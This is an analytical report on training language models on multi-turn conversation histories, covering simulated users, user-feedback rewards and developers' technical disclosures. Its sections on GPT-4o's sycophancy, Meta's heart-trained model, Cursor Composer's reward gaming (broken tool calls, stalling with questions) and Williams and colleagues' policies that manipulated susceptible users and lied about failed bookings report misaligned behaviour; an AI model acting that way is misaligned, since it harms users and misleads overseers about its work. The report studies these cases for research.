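Even if the current policy writes every turn, it may be trained on a different context from the one it saw when writing. Software for long tool-using sessions often shortens or summarises the history before the policy reads it, but then trains the policy on the full record. Deleting a reasoning model's old thinking can cause a similar problem.

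Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, explain why this matters for algorithms such as PPO and GRPO. For each token, these algorithms compare the probability under the new weights with the probability when the policy wrote it. With a shortened history, the comparison becomes

π_new(token | full history) / π_old(token | shortened history).

Before the first update, the weights are the same, so the ratio should be 1. But if a token's probability was 0.5 after the summary and is 0.4 after the full history, the ratio is 0.8. The algorithm treats this as a change in the policy, although only the context has changed.

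RTPO saves the exact text the policy read and trains on it, and its average ratio stayed at 1.0. With GRPO, the ratio rose from 0.89 to 0.97 over 30 steps on maths tasks, but only from about 0.80 to 0.83 over 14 steps on knowledge tasks. Losing the history may do more harm than the mismatch. In a separate comparison, RTPO's policy had the full history throughout and scored 70.0 percent on the AIME 2025 maths competition, compared with 26.7 percent in the main experiment. Li and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the full history.

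The policy can also change before a long conversation ends. When many conversations run in parallel, the short ones finish first, and training on them changes the weights while older weights are still generating the long ones. RTPO works backwards from the last turn of a stored conversation. At each turn, the newest policy writes several alternatives and continues each one to the end of the conversation. The turns before that point still come from the slightly older policy at the start of the cycle.

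Li and colleagues compared fresh continuations with reused ones on four sets of search questions. Fresh continuations led to more correct answers on the three smaller sets (30 versus 24 out of 103, 15 versus 8 out of 100, and 19 versus 12 out of 200) and fewer on the largest (254 versus 261 out of 2,096). Chance could explain any of these differences.

### What the compounding-error bound limits

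*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* offers a mathematical argument against logged contexts. Let J be a policy's expected total reward over a conversation of H turns, numbered from 0, and let R_max be the largest possible reward per turn. For two policies π and π′, let ε_i measure how much their choices of reply differ at turn i, averaged over the contexts that π′ produces. Wang and colleagues prove that

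|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) ε_i, summed over i = 0, …, H − 1.

A different reply at turn i can affect the reward at that turn and every later one, H − i turns in all. Suppose the deviation is 0.02 throughout, meaning the policies place one percent of their probability on different replies.

| Length | Calculation | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 0.02 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) | 0.30 × R_max |
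| 10 turns | 0.02 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) | 1.10 × R_max |

Doubling the length makes the limit almost four times as large. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, the limit is 6 percent of the highest possible total reward for five turns and 11 percent for ten.

Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that errors in training on logged contexts compound quadratically. The theorem limits how far the returns of any two policies can differ, in either direction, and a trained policy may differ from the one that wrote the logs because it has improved. The same inequality holds for a policy trained on self-generated contexts. The proof doesn't compare the two ways of training, so it can't show that logged contexts do worse.

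The quadratic growth also requires a reward at every turn. In the experiments that accompany the theorem, the only reward comes at the end. The same proof then gives R_max Σ ε_i, which grows in proportion to the number of turns, from 0.10 × R_max for five turns to 0.20 × R_max for ten.

The intuition behind the argument is still reasonable. Wang and colleagues imagine a maths tutor that makes a mistake on its first turn, and the student objects. A policy trained only on flawless expert conversations has no training in recovering from such mistakes. However, the logs in their experiment appear to come from conversations with the untrained version of the policy, so they should include plenty of that model's mistakes.

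A second theorem has the same form but replaces ε_i with the gap between a simulated and a real user at each turn. It has the same limitation, and a developer can't use it to determine how realistic a particular simulator is.

### Logged contexts against two simulators

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two tasks. In the first, it helped a user revise a document and was scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. In the second, it helped a simulated student solve hard maths problems. Each conversation had up to seven exchanges. The plain simulator was Qwen2.5-7B instructed to act like a user, and the calibrated simulator was the same model after fine-tuning on logged user turns.

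The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs, each with 200 test items per task.

| Training | Editing score | Maths accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 57.3 |
| CollabLLM, reproduced with offline DPO | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 57.7 |
| Logged contexts | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 59.4 |
| Plain simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 57.7 |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 63.1 |

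Wang and colleagues say that interactive training consistently outperforms training on logged contexts. With the plain simulator, it did so in maths but not in editing, where the interactively trained policy scored 7.7 points lower than the one trained on logged contexts and also lower than the untrained model. It also had the lower average across the two tasks. With the calibrated simulator, interactive training did better on both tasks, but its 0.8-point lead in editing was smaller than the variation between runs. Its 6.5-point lead in maths is the best evidence for the claim.

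Wang and colleagues present calibration as a way to match human behaviour, but their simulator learned to imitate user turns written by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the tests and judged the maths answers. The policy trained with the calibrated simulator had in effect practised with an imitation of the model used to test it, which could account for some of its advantage. A test with real users, or with a simulator from an unrelated family of models, would help to settle this.

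### What a policy can learn from a simulated user

A simulated user has no real task to complete, and a message such as "thanks, that's perfect" doesn't affect the policy's reward unless the developer counts it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the reward depended only on the final document or answer. But the simulator's messages affect what the policy reads next and can end the conversation, so the policy can still learn to exploit the simulator's weaknesses.

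Wang and colleagues describe two such weaknesses in plain simulators. They accept wrong answers too readily, and they reveal information from the reference solution, which is in their instructions. Praise carried no reward, so the policy probably gained more from the leaks. It could learn to write vague replies that get the simulator to reveal the solution, and would then do worse with a user who reveals less. This would fit the drop in editing scores, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

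Models can exploit simple feedback too. If a question has four options and the user replies "incorrect" to each wrong answer, a model that never repeats itself will find the right one by its fourth attempt without knowing anything about the subject. Mu and colleagues found examples of such guessing and connected it with UFO, which strongly discourages repeated answers.

Some of these tricks would fail with real people, who don't have a solution to leak, but others might still work. For example, if a developer rewarded the policy for how satisfied the simulated baker sounds at the end, the policy could learn to praise her dough and promise a perfect loaf, which might also please a real baker.

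## Training on real users' conversations with the deployed model

Developers can avoid the weaknesses of simulated users by training on conversations between a released model and people using it for their own tasks, but they then depend on whatever feedback those people leave.

Suppose the baker has her sourdough conversation with a released chatbot. After a3, she might press the thumbs-up button, reply that eleven at night is too late for her, or close the app. The developer logs the conversation and can use it in two ways. It can keep the turns before a3 as a logged context and have the next version of the chatbot write a new reply. It can also turn her reaction into a reward. No user has reacted to the new version's replies yet, so the developer usually trains a second model to predict reactions from a context and a reply.

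Explicit ratings are easy to interpret, but few users leave them. Follow-up messages are much more common and can show what went wrong, though a model has to classify "what about rye flour?" as a complaint or a new question. Nearly every user produces data on retention (whether they come back) or acceptance (whether they keep what the model wrote), but it can be hard to tell which reply made a user leave.

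Anthropic's and Meta's annotators compared two replies to the same context, so anything the context added equally to both replies' scores cancelled out in the Bradley-Terry formula. Users normally see only one reply, so the effect of the context doesn't cancel. A model that predicts single ratings can do well by learning that role-play gets more hearts than tax questions, without learning much about which replies are better.

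### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so its account doesn't show that thumbs-up data alone caused the problem. Such data wasn't entirely new to OpenAI's training, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, describes it as part of how the company normally teaches its models.

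Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update, which is another example of the outer loop of selection. Users in a small live test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning only briefly. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, OpenAI rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. This is consistent with one-step training on logged contexts, but a "prompt" could be a single question or a long conversation, and OpenAI doesn't say who wrote any assistant turns in it. It also doesn't say whether a thumbs-up on a3 gave any credit to a1 and a2, or which turns were included in the training loss. An earlier ChatGPT model must have written the replies that users rated, but OpenAI may have trained the policy on different conversations.

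In the first post, OpenAI blames an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This could discourage flattery that users later regret. But if OpenAI did this by rewarding a reply based on the user's later reactions, it would also give the model an incentive to steer the user.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published more detail about training on users' reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The training signal is the heart that users can attach to a reply from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. The correlation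 may arise because people who already like the assistant both give more hearts and keep using it.

The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of history, the latest user message, a reply, and whether the reply got a heart. The deployed assistant had therefore written the earlier assistant turns in the history. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to score well on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested three versions on live users.

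| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies. But the model's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for the version with the smaller weight.

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the bread dialogue, such training would discourage a question like the one in a1. Although the training scored single replies, it changed how conversations continued, because the timing of users' hearts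 influenced what the classifier rewarded.

### Complaints as corrections

A user's follow-up message can show how to improve a reply as well as whether it was good. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. In 26.5 percent of them, the user tried again with a correction, clarification or other feedback, while only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction.

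In one of their methods, a model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite the unsatisfactory reply, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the rewrite. Suppose a2 recommends an evening bake and the baker objects in u3 that the loaf has to go in the oven at seven in the morning. The chosen reply is then the rewritten a2, the rejected reply is the original, and the context is (u1, a1, u2).

But the baker hasn't mentioned seven o'clock at that point. If the rewritten a2 includes the deadline, the pair rewards the policy for adding a detail it couldn't have gotten from the conversation so far. Jin and colleagues drop rewrites that score worse than the original and filter the remaining pairs for quality, which may remove some of these cases. Without the filtering, their main score rose by 2.5 points instead of 23.4.

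A bigger complication is that the users were complaining about GPT's replies, which Jin and colleagues replaced. To avoid training a Llama model on GPT's writing, they kept only WildChat's user messages and had Llama 3.1 8B write new assistant turns. As in HelpSteer3, the users never read these new turns, so the rejected reply is apparently not the one that disappointed them. Training started from the same Llama model, so an earlier version of the policy wrote the assistant turns in the contexts.

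Training still improved the Llama model's ratings. OpenAI's o3 compared its replies with ChatGPT's originals on held-out conversations and preferred Llama's 32.5 percent of the time before training and 52.0 percent afterwards. A version trained on rewrites made without using the old reply or the user's follow-up reached 46.3 percent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on users' feedback. Ten people who rated 50 turns each preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6 percent of the time.

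A second method doesn't depend on users complaining. The model writes 64 replies to a user's request, and a reward model picks the best and worst using a summary of that user's past preferences. This raised o3's preference rate to 51.3 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for a similar method without the summary.

Jin and colleagues expect major gains from having a deployed model continually learn from its own users, but they used fixed data and didn't test this.

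### Newer conversations and old habits

Nie and colleagues' experiment with Meta's character chatbots is a better test of whether it matters which model wrote the context. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint with reinforcement learning, one on contexts from the latest model's conversations and the other on contexts from older models' conversations. In both runs, the policy wrote only the final reply.

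In a live test, the copy trained on newer conversations did 10.6 percent better on engagement depth (how much people used it, among those who used it at all) and 1.6 percent better on breadth (how regularly people used it). This suggests between-round influence can be useful, because the latest model's conversations contain the kinds of turns the next version will have to continue. But the user messages were newer too, and people's interests or favourite characters may have changed. Having the latest model rewrite the older assistant turns wouldn't fully separate these effects, since those turns would be back-filled.

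Training on old assistant turns can also pass on bad habits. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from their reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them directly. The policy's emoji use still rose from an average of 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns. That is plausible, but the reward model may still have given higher scores to the cheerful wording that tends to accompany emojis. Training on the same contexts with the emojis removed would test their explanation more directly. The team now cleans its training contexts as well as monitoring replies.

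Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict several user reactions, including whether a person would continue within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up, but decided against using these predictions directly as rewards. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question, leaving it instead on the final answer or during the farewells. The share of positive reactions also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could rely on the type of use instead of the quality of the reply. Some predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. The last two problems are to be expected when the replies being compared don't share the same context.

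The team used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help rank candidate replies. Its main reward, based on annotators' preferences, could also be misleading. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, but the new version's engagement depth with live users fell by 2.9 percent.

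### Retraining within hours

Meta released eight versions of its character model in about nine months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described updating its models several times a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit as she types. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

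0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make one only when p is above 25 percent. The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer bad ones. Tab doesn't hold conversations, but an accepted suggestion becomes part of the file that the model reads before making the next one.

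Cursor's Composer is an agent that programmers direct through messages. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks for regressions and deploys the result. In a live test of Composer 1.5, its edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

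| Model | Typical time between updates | How user data enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours per training step | Accepted and rejected suggestions give rewards |
| Cursor Composer | As little as 5 hours | Reactions to the agent's work give rewards |
| Meta's character models | About a month | Conversations supply contexts, and reactions help rank replies |
| GPT-4o, up to April 2025 | About two months | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contribute to rewards |

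Composer falls between the two kinds of influence. Anthropic and Meta restarted from an earlier checkpoint in each round, whereas Cursor updates the deployed model's weights and redeploys it. The model being trained generated all or nearly all of the data for each update. If we count the series of updates as one training run, Composer's contexts are self-generated, with real programmers as the users. A session that spans an update could still contain turns from two checkpoints. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether a message expressing dissatisfaction counts against only the last reply or against earlier ones too.

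Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Meta's heart signal, by contrast, made questions rarer. Neither reward reflected whether the user needed to answer a question first.

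### Targeting susceptible users

Programmers can often tell when an edit doesn't work, but users find it harder to judge advice about their own lives, and a model may get better ratings by influencing their judgement. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own latest conversations. Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. They used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones.

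| Setting | Policy's replies per conversation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | To encourage habits such as gambling or drug use |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with extreme views |
| Booking help | 2 | To lie about failed bookings or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | To nudge the user towards the harmful option |

The first two settings reward single replies. In the other two, the score for a whole conversation determines whether all its replies become positive or negative examples, so the first reply's label also depends on what happens later. One appendix describes adding up the ratings and another describes averaging them. The difference matters when conversations vary in length, because adding positive ratings also rewards keeping the user talking.

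The advice setting directly tests the policy's incentive to steer the user. A user who chooses the harmful option has a good experience and tends to rate later replies more highly, so the policy can get higher ratings by influencing what the user does between turns. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. In the booking setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the policy, wrote the opening of the context, including an earlier assistant message and a failed tool call.

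The most worrying result comes from therapy conversations. When only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the policy learned to give it to them and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. It identified them from background notes that described some users as gullible. That description wasn't essential, because the policy learned the harmful behaviour even faster in another test where the only clue was whether the user liked red or blue.

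The policy could also find susceptible users by talking with them. In one version, susceptible users and others began with identical information, so the policy had to rely on how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and in 20 percent of those with others. In a separate test with only subtle clues, the policy had trouble distinguishing the groups based on one message, but not over two turns.

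Two safeguards mostly failed. Mixing in ordinary safety data, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 percent of the training examples. It improved scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, however, which could make a harmful model look safe. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

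These experiments show that such behaviour can emerge, but they don't measure how common it is with real people. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns.

Later evidence from live products supports part of their concern. GPT-4o became more flattering after OpenAI added a reward based on user ratings, and Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Neither account measures whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. Personalisation would make it easier for a model to do so, because the information that helps it give the baker shorter answers can also help it work out what kind of flattery she likes. Jin and colleagues give the policy a summary of each user's preferences, and OpenAI found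 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### What consumer terms allow

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI can still train on the entire conversation, so a thumbs-up on a3 also makes a1 and a2 available for training.

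In its 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic asks users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it may train on their chats. The choice applies to new and resumed conversations, so a resumed chat could include turns by an older Claude model. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if users agree and normally for 30 days if they don't. It excludes deleted conversations from future training. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the policy that took effect in January 2026 also lets Anthropic train on explicit feedback and on chats flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out.

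Permission to train on chats doesn't show how a company uses them. With the baker's conversation, OpenAI or Anthropic could train a model to predict her thumbs-up, have a new policy write a replacement for a3, or fine-tune on every assistant turn. Only the last would directly train the model to write a1 and a2. Meta's papers do describe which parts of its users' conversations became contexts and which reactions became rewards.

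## What developers disclose about the histories they train on

Consumer terms establish which chats a company may train on, but readers need a technical report to learn what the company did with them. Reports from six developers give a rough idea of how much such documents reveal. Each was published between January and October 2026 and covers the post-training of a general-purpose language model: Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026), Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), *Motif 3*, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. Zhipu has released newer models, but its repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, still refers readers to the GLM-5 report.

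Two other large Chinese developers fall outside this rule. MiniMax's page for its M3 model links to a technical report about a faster form of attention. Alibaba's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a multimodal model and cites a blog post for Qwen3.8-Max, the company's model for coding and office work.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google aren't in the sample either, so the counts below don't apply to them. In its posts about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI didn't specify who wrote the earlier assistant turns.

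### The count

The table separates chat preference training from reinforcement learning on tasks with tools. In tool tasks, the policy may write a long history itself, but software, rather than a person, answers it. Two older reports, *Nemotron 3 Super* and Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), add details about loss. A dash means no claim either way, so every count is a minimum.

| Report | Date | Contexts in chat preference training | Text that carries loss | Policy writes several turns in one tool-using episode |
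|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ministral 3* | January 2026 | Policy writes both compared replies | – | – |
| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | – | – | Yes |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | Not stated | No mask stated | Yes |
| *Kimi K3* | July 2026 | – | In *Kimi K2.5*, the main agent's turns but not its helpers' | Yes |
| *Motif 3* | August 2026 | – | All assistant responses, in fine-tuning | – |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | October 2026 | Earlier NVIDIA reports name HelpSteer3 | Output tokens, in fine-tuning, in *Nemotron 3 Super* | Yes |

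At least four of the six developers have the policy itself write several turns within one tool-using episode. At least three of the six describe which text they compute the loss on in some stage of training.

At least one of the six developers, NVIDIA, has named a public multi-turn dataset for chat preference training. But readers must consult the HelpSteer3 paper to learn that 17 models wrote the earlier assistant turns after the users had written their messages. DeepSeek's account of post-training mentions neither multi-turn preference data nor who wrote any earlier chat turns.

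### Histories that software answers

Suppose an agent fixing a bug runs the tests (a1), reads the error, edits a file (a2), reads the result, and runs the tests again (a3). By a3, its context contains the two assistant turns it already wrote and the output they caused. Their effect on a3 is within-run influence, which is now an ordinary part of training for released models.

These histories can be far longer than chats. Llama 3's preference dialogues averaged 3.8 turns. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five further training runs on NVIDIA's released model. They allowed up to 250 turns per episode for software engineering, 200 for tool use, 50 for charts, 20 for documents and one for following constraints. A policy that reached the software engineering limit would write its last reply after 249 earlier replies of its own.

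No amount of flattery changes what a compiler returns. But an agent can alter the files and records that it will read next, and it may gain reward by doing so. In the tool-use run, the normal reward was the share of required criteria the agent met, less a deduction for forbidden content. If the agent made a forbidden change to the simulated world, or caused a side effect that nobody had requested, the reward became

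R = 0.25c − 0.25.

If c is the share of criteria met, an agent that did everything it was asked but also changed something else would earn 0. An agent that tried to reach the system behind the simulation, or to inject instructions into it, earned −0.25. The designers evidently expected that a policy that writes its own history might also tamper with its environment.

Some of the model-written text in such a history can also come from another model. In *Kimi K2.5*, an orchestrator agent assigns work to sub-agents. Moonshot updates only the orchestrator, freezing the sub-agents and leaving their text out of the training objective. The orchestrator therefore doesn't learn to write the sub-agents' reports, though it can influence them through the work it assigns, as an assistant influences a user's replies through the questions it asks.

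Zhipu's two latest model generations differ in how recent their training histories are. According to *GLM-5*, Zhipu trained GLM-4.5's agents through repeated self-distillation, in which a model learns from outputs from its own line of models. This is between-round influence if the developer saves the outputs before the next round. For GLM-5, Zhipu developed algorithms that let the model learn from long interactions while new ones are still running.

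### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4's report gives one of the fuller descriptions of how a released model came to train on its own text. DeepSeek first trains specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. It then combines more than ten of these specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, which replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage it used for the previous version.

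In ordinary distillation, a teacher writes answers and a student learns to imitate them. Here the student writes, and the teachers supply their own probabilities for each next token. The loss is

L = Σ w_i · D_KL(π ‖ π_i),

where π is the student, π_i is specialist i, and w_i is that specialist's weight. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's predictions are from the specialist's, averaged over what the student itself would write.

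The bread dialogue can show the calculation at one token of a3. Suppose the student gives "ten" and "eleven" a probability of 0.5 each as the hour for mixing the dough, while a specialist gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51.

A method that takes less computation uses only the token the student sampled. It would give 1.61 for "ten" or −0.59 for "eleven", so its estimates are right on average but noisy. DeepSeek uses the whole vocabulary because the estimates are steadier.

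DeepSeek says the student learns "on its own generated trajectories". This means the student wrote the text that training compares, but a trajectory could be a whole coding session or just a3. If a developer starts the student from a logged bread dialogue, the description would be accurate whichever model wrote a1 and a2.

This kind of distillation also handles credit differently from ordinary reinforcement learning. As DeepSeek describes it, the loss compares predictions token by token in existing text, so it doesn't appear to give the student extra credit for an a1 that makes a3 easier. But the specialists had been trained with reinforcement learning, and if one of them had learned to steer an episode in its early turns, the student could learn to do the same by matching its predictions.

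DeepSeek has also dropped the usual reward model, which gives each reply a single score. For tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself judges replies against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a similar reward, based on the model's evaluation of its own outputs. The policy then shapes its training as both author and judge, even when it writes only a single reply to a logged context.

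DeepSeek-V4 keeps earlier thinking only when tools are involved. DeepSeek warns that some agent programs pass tool results to the model as user messages, which may not trigger this rule. Whether the model keeps its earlier thinking can therefore depend on how the program labels the same command output.

The infrastructure section describes records that could establish authorship almost completely. DeepSeek's software saves every token as the model generates it, and its sandboxes (isolated computers where agents run commands) log every command and result in order. Engineers can use these logs to trace the origin of each change and replay a session.

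DeepSeek saves the tokens of a reply mainly so that it can resume after an interruption. Restarting interrupted replies from scratch could distort the data. Suppose a 1,000-token reply has a 90 percent chance of finishing without interruption, and the risk per token is constant. A 10,000-token reply then has about a 35 percent chance. If the software discarded interrupted replies and generated new ones, and the model was equally likely to start a short or a long one, about 72 percent of the finished replies would be short. The model would then train on histories in which short replies were overrepresented.

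All of this concerns text generated during training. For ordinary conversations, the report doesn't identify who wrote a1 and a2 or specify whether the first fine-tuning stage computes loss on them. DeepSeek's own tests suggest that conversations deserve attention. On its hardest writing prompts, which include multi-turn ones, Claude Opus 4.5 won 52.0 percent of comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro won 45.9 percent. The result doesn't separate multi-turn prompts from the others or measure the effect of the histories in the training data.

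### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA's reports make it easier to follow one kind of task from its creation to its use in training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes questions about the financial filings of large American companies.

1. A teacher model reads part of a filing and writes the sort of question an analyst might ask.
2. NVIDIA checks that the question has an answer and that the answer is good, partly by having models vote.
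3. Teacher models solve the question again with tools for searching filings, parsing documents and retrieving evidence. NVIDIA verifies the results.
4. Depending on how hard the question proved, it goes into the pool for supervised fine-tuning or the pool for reinforcement learning.

Who writes the earlier assistant turns depends on whether a question is in the fine-tuning pool or the reinforcement learning pool. In fine-tuning, the policy learns from a teacher's searches, so another model wrote a1 and a2. In reinforcement learning, the policy presumably runs its own searches, and each one affects what it reads next. Two questions about the same filing can therefore have earlier assistant turns written by different models because one question was harder. Both pools use the same tools, so the transcript's format may not show which model wrote those turns.

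Over the past year, NVIDIA has also moved chat and tool training closer together. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes separate stages for tasks with checkable answers, long software engineering episodes, and RLHF. A last stage trained only a small extra part of the network, which predicts several tokens ahead, on the model's own responses. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a single stage covers terminal use, software engineering, search, chat and many other tasks, with 16 attempts per sample. NVIDIA varied the programs that connect the model to its tools so that the model wouldn't depend on one format of history.

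For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA combined reinforcement learning on checkable tasks with RLHF. Each sample goes to an automatic checker or a reward model, depending on its environment. A single training run can therefore include an episode in which the policy wrote dozens of turns and a chat in which it added one reply to a logged context. A developer could accurately describe that run as "multi-turn reinforcement learning" even if the policy wrote only one reply in each chat. It is an open question whether habits rewarded in long tool episodes, where early turns can be credited for later success, carry over to conversations with people.

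NVIDIA may also have trained on whole conversations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, lists multi-turn dialogue among the 21 environment configurations used for Nemotron 3 Super, which produced 1.2 million attempts in total. However, "multi-turn" could describe logged contexts as well as self-generated ones.

### What "online" and "on-policy" leave open

*Ministral 3* uses "online" for a method that generates its preference pairs during training. For each example, Mistral samples "two candidate responses from the current policy" and has a reward model compare them. Ordinary DPO treats one reply as the winner. Mistral instead weights each reply by its probability of being preferred, p and 1 − p, which amounts to a loss of the form

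L = −p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ).

Here Δ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula. If p is 0.8, the loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) is also 0.8, so a narrow preference doesn't keep pushing the two replies' log-ratios further apart.

If Mistral applied the method to the baker's conversation with GPT-4o, the pair would be online even though another company's model wrote the history. Mistral found that online pairs worked significantly better than offline ones and were particularly useful against replies that never end. These benefits come from comparing the policy's own replies, regardless of who wrote the context.

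| Description | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | The current policy wrote both compared replies | Who wrote the turns before them |
| On-policy distillation | The student wrote the text on which training compares it with its teachers | Whether that text is one reply or a whole episode |
| Asynchronous reinforcement learning | Generation continues while training updates the weights | How many versions of the policy wrote one episode |
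| Multi-turn training | The context contains several turns | Whether the policy wrote them, and whether a person, a simulator or a tool answered |

Which model version wrote each turn matters more as episodes get longer. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes separating generation from training so that neither has to wait for the other. *Kimi K3* reports saving the state of unfinished episodes and their sandboxes, with histories of up to a million tokens. If an episode pauses and resumes after the weights change, an older version wrote a1 and a newer one wrote a200. People would normally call the whole episode on-policy, and the versions may be only a few updates apart. But the older version's turns still influence the newer version within a single training run, which the labels "logged" and "self-generated" don't capture.

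*Kimi K3*, a set of third-party study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on Moonshot's report, describes nine expert models that differ in subject and in how long they think, followed by on-policy distillation from several teachers. Each expert writes the histories for its own reinforcement learning, but the final model writes those used in distillation, where the experts only supply probabilities. A claim that Kimi K3 trained on its own turns is therefore true of distillation but needs qualifying for the experts' reinforcement learning.

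### What outsiders could check

A few pieces of information would settle most of these cases, and some releases already include them.

| Question about a2 | What would answer it | Examples of what is public |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote it? | An author field | OpenAssistant has one for each message, while WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M have one for each conversation |
| Did it exist before the user wrote u3? | A creation time for every message, including replacements | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 come with papers that disclose the back-filling |
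| Did the policy write it during the run? | A generation log with the version of the weights | DeepSeek describes detailed internal logs |
| Did it carry loss? | The training code together with the settings used | NVIDIA has released its training code |

Author fields need to be attached to messages rather than conversations, because several models can write one conversation, as in LMArena's newer data.

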